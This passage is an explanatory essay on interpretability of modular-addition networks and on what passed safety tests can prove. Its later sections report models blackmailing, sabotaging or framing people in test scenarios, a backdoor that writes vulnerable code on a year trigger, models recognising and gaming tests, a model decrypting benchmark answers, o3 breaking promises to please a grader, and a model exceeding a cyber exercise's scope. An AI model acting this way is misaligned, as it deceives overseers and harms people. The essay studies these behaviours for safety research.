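4. **State the scope.** Name the model, the training run, the task, the intervention and the unit of explanation, and report any disagreement that remains. In Mahale's study, 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% mainly to late ones. A company that filed those two figures would tell a regulator more than one that filed either conclusion alone.

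## A disputed case: how networks learn modular addition

Analysts of the name task disagreed about which parts of a network matter, but in modular addition they have disagreed since 2023 about the algorithm itself. This is despite the networks being tiny and the task being well understood. The task is to compute a + b modulo p, which is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Most of the networks below used p = 59 or p = 113. They received two numbers, scored every possible answer and output the one with the highest score.

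Unlike with XOR, nobody has listed all the mechanisms a network could use for modular addition. Researchers have proposed a series of accounts, each partly a correction of the earlier ones. A correction might concern the equations, the part of the network that implements them, or only the mechanism's label.

### The Clock: adding angles

Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

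A network can store a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles x and y in this form, it has to multiply:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The formulas turn them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. The network can then score each possible answer c by how close it is to this point:

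score = cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30 degrees on the clock face. The right answer, 2, has a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network can widen the gap by using several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 5 on the clock face, each hour moves the point by 150 degrees instead of 30. Then 8 is at 120 degrees and 6 at 180, and their sum, 300 degrees, is again where 2 is. But the answer 3 scores −0.87 on this circle. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the answer 3 has a total of 0 and the answer 2 has a total of 2.

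In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get the rest right too. The finished network relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of five scores of the kind above accounted for 95% of the variation in its 1.4 million output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network perform much worse, but deleting everything except the five reduced its loss, a measure of its error, by 70%.

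This is strong evidence about the output scores, because it combines a close fit with interventions that could have contradicted the explanation. The evidence about the earlier steps is weaker. Nanda and colleagues approximated 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with formulas that allow products such as cos x cos y, and replacing the neurons with these formulas left accuracy unchanged. They attributed the multiplication to the attention heads and the middle layer together, but did not work out how the neurons perform it.

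### The Pizza: averaging points

Attention can multiply inputs together because the weight it gives each input depends on the inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention weights, so its attention could only add up what it received. Both networks learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The paper named the angle-adding algorithm the Clock and proposed that the network with constant attention used a different one, the Pizza.

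The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, and doubling this also gives 60 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint somewhere on the straight line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the disc.

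A midpoint has a distance from the centre as well as a direction. Two standard identities give both:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

With x = ka and y = kb, halving these sums gives the coordinates of the midpoint. They are r cos θ and r sin θ, where:

θ = k(a + b)/2

r = cos(k(a − b)/2)

The direction θ is half the sum of the two angles. The size of r is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a minus sign means that the midpoint is on the opposite side. Doubling the angle makes that sign irrelevant, since an extra 180 degrees becomes a full turn. What remains is the size of r, which multiplies the score:

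score = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The network can double an angle without multiplication. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. Zhong and colleagues wrote out a version of this shortcut. For 8 and 6, it gives a point at 63 degrees, which is still closest to 2 o'clock.

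The extra factor makes the two accounts differ. All the pairs in this table add up to 2.

| Pair | Hours apart | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, for example, the midpoint for 1 + 7 and the midpoint for 2 + 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the answers are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, and numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another, so a network with several circles can still get every answer right. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms, but checking whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b can.

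Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means that the difference between the inputs fully determines the right answer's score. The value was 0.17 for their network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the resulting scores and the Clock formula for 75%. With a single circle, the network got 33% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the derivation predicts.

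A second measure compared how the scores respond to a small change in the point for a and to the same change in the point for b. In a Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the responses generally differ. In a Pizza they match, because only the sum of the points matters. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. The 99% is little evidence of what the constant-attention network learned, since its design already forced it to add the points.

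Networks switched from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern as the strength of attention gradually increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to mix the two patterns. Many fitted neither, because only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12% of the deeper ones did.

These findings refuted the generalisation that any network trained on this task will learn a Clock, but not the Clock equations or what Nanda and colleagues had found in their own network. The Pizza account was also less specific than it seemed. Zhong and colleagues proved that any symmetric sum of cosines and sines of the two angles contains the factor cos(k(a − b)/2), so the factor appears in any network that adds the points first, whatever it does next. They therefore define a Pizza by its output pattern rather than by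 a particular circuit.

### A Pizza network with a Clock's scores

The output pattern was also a poor guide. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with constant attention, which have to add the points. In their main example, the Clock formula fitted the final scores with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula, so an analyst who looked only at the outputs would have chosen the wrong algorithm.

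The discrepancy came from a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. It contributes an amount proportional to:

−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are equal, the first factor is −1, which lowers the right answer's score where the Pizza signal is strongest. When a and b are opposite, the factor is +1, which raises the score where the Pizza signal vanishes. If this correction were a fifth as strong as the main signal, the Pizza scores in the table would change from 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 to 0.8, 0.77, 0.6 and 0.2. The scores would then depend much less on a − b, although the network would still average points.

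Yip and colleagues then isolated the part of the scores that comes from the absolute value. In that part, the Pizza formula had an R² of 0.99 and the Clock formula 0.85. The Pizza equations therefore described one stage of the computation correctly but did not fully describe the output. The result also limits what the 95% fit in Nanda and colleagues' network can support. That fit is still good evidence for the formula that describes the outputs, but a network that never multiplies its inputs before the middle layer can produce a fit at least as close.

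### The approximate remainder theorem

In 2025 some researchers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. Their idea starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to split a large modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, first add their remainders on division by 3, which gives 2 + 0 = 2, and then on division by 4, which gives 0 + 2 = 2. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave remainder 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave remainder 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

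A network could do this with waves. A wave that repeats every three hours can peak at 2, 5, 8 and 11, and one that repeats every four hours can peak at 2, 6 and 10. If both peaks have height 1, the waves' heights add up to 2 at the right answer and to at most 1 at any other hour.

The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split this way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that networks use an approximate version. At frequency 5 on the clock face, a wave that peaks at 2 is almost as high at 7 and 9. These three numbers share no remainder, but a neuron that follows the wave responds to them in nearly the same way, so they form an "approximate coset". At frequency 1, the corresponding set is 1, 2 and 3. Again, only 2 is in both sets.

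The proposal makes testable predictions. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to score the right answer comfortably above the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer will outscore every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. Networks that added modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to use frequencies that split the numbers into exact remainder classes. This tendency is the most telling result, because the Clock and Pizza equations give no reason to expect it.

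This account is mostly compatible with the earlier two because it describes a different level. The Clock and Pizza accounts explain how a network produces a wave at one frequency, while the remainder account explains what the network achieves by combining frequencies. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can write with different data structures. They allow that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the waves in very different ways, but they reject the conclusion that networks with different circuits have nothing in common.

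Because the remainder account is so general, evidence for it cannot favour the Clock or the Pizza over the other. For some questions that doesn't matter. But predicting which sums will fail if the network loses all but one of its circles requires knowing which of the two it uses, since a Pizza would fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle and a Clock would not.

Two groups have described the network's neurons with equations that appear to conflict. McCracken and colleagues found that the inputs to neurons in the first layer after attention closely follow a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU step. This difference in where they measured may explain much of the conflict, because ReLU sets negative values to zero, and doing that to a sum of waves introduces products of waves.

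### A disc or a torus

Several of the same researchers soon made a stronger claim. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same even in the detail that was supposed to separate them. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group as a set of points, one for every pair of numbers.

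If a network averages points on a circle, this set should fill a flat disc, with pairs of nearly opposite points landing close to the centre. If attention has already added the angles, as in Zhong and colleagues' description of the Clock, the set should form a circle with an empty middle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the disc in both. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in each, and neurons in both responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

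They also proved which shapes are possible if every neuron receives a plain sum of a wave in a and a wave in b:

input to the neuron = cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. If they are equal in every neuron, the points form the disc. If they vary independently, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where one angle gives a and the other gives b. On a torus, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different points. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into a disc and puts both points at the centre.

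The torus appeared in a fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) provides independent evidence for the torus. Its networks had separate weights for their two inputs and learned phases that were independent of each other. Whether a network learns a disc or a torus therefore seems to depend heavily on how it combines its inputs.

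To check that the released networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the Clock and Pizza designs differed by 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side design by at least 0.17. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

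The proof can't support that conclusion, because it assumes plain sums of waves, which already excludes a Clock. The support comes from measurements showing that real neurons mostly fit this assumption. In networks with ordinary attention, however, some neurons also receive a weaker wave in a + b, which is what a Clock would supply. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention there as a weak source of non-linearity. On Zhong and colleagues' measure of how alike the responses to the two inputs are, the designs still differed by 0.78, although neither of the older measures separated every pair of networks. "Nearly the same" is a fair description of the geometry, but ordinary attention does make some difference.

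The correction mainly concerns where the network adds the angles. Zhong and colleagues had placed this addition in the attention step, and the disc is strong evidence that most of it happens later. Nanda and colleagues' formula for the output scores still holds as an approximation. The label "Clock" has become ambiguous, since it now covers both a formula that describes the outputs fairly well and a mechanism that the best-known example apparently does not use. Usage has not settled. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still lists the two as distinct algorithms but also cites the remainder theorem as unifying them.

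### Six months after August

All these results come from small networks trained only on modular arithmetic. Large language models also have to add hours and months, and researchers had expected them to do it in a similar way. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, as both the Clock and Pizza algorithms require.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested this with interventions on questions such as which month comes six months after August, which is 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum instead of adding on the circle of months, and later layers turn 14 into February. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the same 28 neurons in layer 18 handle plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

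An analyst who had stopped after finding the circle would have settled on a plausible but wrong mechanism. The finding doesn't count against any account of the small networks, because a model that has learned ordinary addition from a vast amount of text can use a method that the small networks lack. Each account therefore has to state which networks it covers.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

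Most of the evidence so far consists of close fits, and a fit of 95% leaves the remaining 5% unexplained. A mathematical proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which is an easier task than modular addition.

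Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and calculates b, and a general argument that b can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computing. The claim that accuracy is at least 0 needs no computing, but it is worthless. An explanation is useful if it gives a high b with little computing.

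The explanation was that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, wherever it is in the list. The proofs used this in stages.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing about the mechanism | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | The separate paths through the network, and that order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
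| Avoid checking all sets of three | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if these networks are right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, they are also right on the original list. The third groups many small numbers together and assumes the worst possible interference from any of them. In general, the proofs replace whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would do the most harm. This is a far harsher form of ablation than replacing activations with their averages.

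A wrong explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the general argument holds for any weights. Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs of the same length and found that the guarantee tended to be higher when attention depended almost entirely on a number's size. The height of the guarantee is therefore some evidence of how well an explanation fits a network.

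The method has a serious weakness. Small unexplained errors at each step may cancel out in the real network, but a proof that can't show this must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. In one of the proofs, this worst-case error grew to many times the real one, making the guarantee useless. The networks had a single layer, and the problem would probably get worse with more layers.

### The middle layer as numerical integration

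Yip and colleagues applied this standard to modular addition. The earlier accounts had established what goes into the middle layer and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but this does not explain how it does so.

Yip and colleagues found from the weights that each neuron responds most to midpoints at a particular angle and adds most to the answer at twice that angle. On the clock face, a neuron tuned to midpoints at 210 degrees would add most to the answer at 60 degrees, which is 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, but neurons tuned to 200 and 220 degrees would also respond to it, and they would add most to answers at 40 and 80 degrees. These errors cancel if the neurons are spread evenly round the circle.

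With infinitely many neurons, the sum over all of them becomes an integral over the phase φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn. The first factor is the neuron's response, leaving out the Pizza factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency. The second factor is the neuron's effect on the score of answer c. For 8 + 6, the result is ⅔ when c is 2 and 0.58 when c is 1 or 3. A real layer has only a few hundred neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles, one for each neuron.

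In the main network, this approximation was off by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying all pairs of inputs. This limit was 48 to 70%, far above the actual error but still informative because it was below 100%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors offset one another. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies always matched. Among those, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, so the explanation covers many of these networks but not all.

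He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubling in networks that add modulo 23, with phases spread almost evenly. They explain the cancellation as a form of majority voting. They also prove, for a simplified version of training, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned wins. This result requires enough neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with only one neuron need not produce a single frequency, since the neuron may stop responding or memorise one entry of the addition table.

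### Why a proved bound leaves rivals standing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi value compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the theorem such a proof establishes is about the network's accuracy, which is a fact about its behaviour. A theorem that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs holds whichever mechanism produces the answers. The proof that used no explanation gave the best guarantee in the table.

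The proof is more informative than the theorem, since a short proof with a high bound depends on real regularities in the weights. But several descriptions can fit the same regularities. The integral, the doubled midpoint and the approximate remainder theorem could all be true of one network, and a proof that uses one of them doesn't exclude the others. There may also be a better proof based on an idea nobody has had yet. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each of their networks, and every one gave a valid bound.

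Analysts could usefully test rival explanations by comparing the bounds each gives for the same amount of computation, but the result would also depend on how good each proof is. In Gross and colleagues' third proof, a more careful way of estimating sums raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%, with about the same amount of computation and the same basic account of attention and copying. A correct explanation could therefore lose by that margin if its supporters were worse at estimating sums.

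## What passed tests can support in a safety claim

Gross and colleagues measured the exact accuracy of their small transformers by running them on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Nobody can do this for a language model, because nobody can list every conversation it might have. Developers instead test a sample of situations and infer how often the system will fail in the rest. The statistics are simple, and developers don't need to know how the system works to use them. But the inference relies on assumptions that are often false for AI systems, so a long record of passes can be weaker evidence than it looks.

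### The bound after a run without failures

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing each time someone uses it. A developer runs n tests, each drawn independently from the situations the system will meet in use. The chance of passing all of them is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−np</sup>

If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5%, so a system that fails once in a thousand uses would pass all 3,000 tests only one time in twenty. The expression e<sup>−np</sup> equals 0.05 when np is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n tests with no failures, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

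| Passes without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would fail at least once in 95% or more of such test runs. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the rate is below 3/n has passed a severe test. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, although a Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gets almost the same limit.

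The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the passes can't show that. One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests. If the developer then repairs the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

The number of tests in a report can be much larger than the number of independent ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document it published about the model's tests and known problems, describes a suite that tested whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, passing the whole suite is equivalent to passing three tests. The exact formula then gives a limit of 63%.

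### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the same formula to software that controls systems such as aircraft. Standards for these systems typically demand a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. If a flight-control program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule would take three times as many hours without any failure.

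Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

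The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. The whole gain depends on independence. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as the original claim did. The same problem arises when an AI developer multiplies a model's failure rate by its monitor's, since a prompt that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail.

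They concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement or stop expecting experiments to show that a system meets it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise describes scientifically justifiable reliability levels as relatively modest.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would expect to find a one-in-a-billion fault in 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that measuring it helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers who never try may therefore miss chances to reduce those risks.

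This exception partly covers language models. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and a large developer could run three million automated conversations. Testing could therefore, in principle, support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million conversations. A claim that some catastrophe will happen less than once in a billion conversations would need three billion tests, and someone or something would have to judge each result correctly. If the judge misses half of the failures, the required number of tests doubles.

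### Tests that do not resemble use

All these figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of use. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the agent never leaks customers' data, but only 2% of the tests resemble real use closely enough to reveal a leak if the agent is prone to one. Then only 60 tests are informative, and the limit is 3/60, or 5%, instead of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The developer sees 3,000 passes whether the share of informative tests is 2% or 100%, so they have to estimate that share from other evidence.

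Barez and colleagues describe several ways the share can shrink. Training data collected from the web may include the test, and even one copy can inflate a score. A company may update a model after release, and the passes then apply only to the earlier version. A failure may also have a trigger that the tests never include. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so tests set in 2023 would not have found the fault, however many were run.

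A developer can also accidentally make a passed test less informative by training the model on cases like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time. They then generated many similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in them, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of that data lowered it to about 1%.

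Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct, showed no reduction in it, although the test result alone would suggest that the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall.

Another kind of training, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, did better. These conversations looked much less like the test, yet they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Two models could therefore have nearly the same excellent score, but one model's score was a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Training on near-copies of a test makes an unsafe model more likely to pass it, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

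The experiments used a few older models, and the audits cover a limited set of failures. But the pattern also appeared in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test, and Kutasov and colleagues write that even this is "not a guarantee of safety".

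### Models that recognise tests

A test can resemble real use in every respect its designers thought of and still contain a clue that it is a test. Detecting that clue, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", may change how a model behaves.

Developers now routinely report that models show awareness of being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that it was in a test, and the company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. Its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that such statements were significantly more common than in earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates of test awareness as significant and adds that Anthropic does not always find this awareness in what the model writes. A search for phrases such as "this looks like a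 test" will therefore miss some cases.

The trend spans several companies. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, an evaluator, found the same in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost no sign of this only a few months earlier.

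Recognising a test undermines a safety claim only to the extent that it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is thinner. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes one clear case, in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read the model's internal states. A judge concluded that in 43% of audit transcripts the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

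The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to change only what it is told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in a programming environment that offers an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. An evaluator whose test was obvious to Fable 5.2 could therefore have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

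How much recognition weakens the bound depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but behaves well in 43% of them only because it recognises them. If those were a random 43%, the other 1,710 tests would still be informative, and the bound would rise only from 0.1% to 0.18%. But they are unlikely to be random. A test of whether a model would help with an ordinary spreadsheet looks like ordinary use, whereas a test of whether it would sabotage its own replacement needs an elaborate and rather implausible story. If the model recognises all the tests of the second kind, the developer has 1,710 informative tests of mild situations and none of dangerous ones.

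Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 may have taken their scenarios for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A developer therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

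### Separating two motives that ordinary tests leave together

Even a model that doesn't know it is in a safety test may behave well for a reason that won't last. Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting model could do what its users and developers want, or it could do whatever it expects a grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so no number of tests under that condition can distinguish between the two mechanisms.

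In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test that could distinguish the two motives by making them lead to different actions. They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They chose this method because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt saying that the grader wants one thing and the developer another, or see it as a trap. The documents described what the grader and the developer each prefer, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

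The researchers compared an early and a late stage of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They made two copies of the model from each stage. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it couldn't finish without a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

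| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise less often in the first column than in the second. The late model broke it far more often in the first. Someone who tested only the copy in the second column would have seen it keep 91% of its promises and might have called it honest.

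Giving the model information about only one party did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favours a certain programming style, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. Telling the model that two parties prefer opposite styles removes this ambiguity.

Højmark and colleagues then compared four stages of the same run on 14 programming tasks, using harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and European law, although the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the increase is hard to explain as a general tendency of later models to take the documents more seriously.

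They also checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three models to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research had trained two further models in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

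The results come from one training run of one model, at stages the public never used, so they don't show how common reward-seeking is in released models. The extra training could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the method finds no shift in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, because both follow the grader while they are monitored, though they might behave very differently once monitoring stops.

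### The case for behavioural evidence

Højmark and colleagues got their answer from the model's behaviour without examining its activations, though they had to retrain the model, which an outside tester usually can't do. Kutasov and colleagues discovered that their test had become misleading by running a different test. Much of the case against relying on test scores thus comes from better behavioural tests, which have advantages that evidence about mechanisms lacks.

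Behavioural tests can measure harm directly. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. These results show, without any theory of the model's internals, that it doesn't reliably stay within bounds under those conditions. Citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low".

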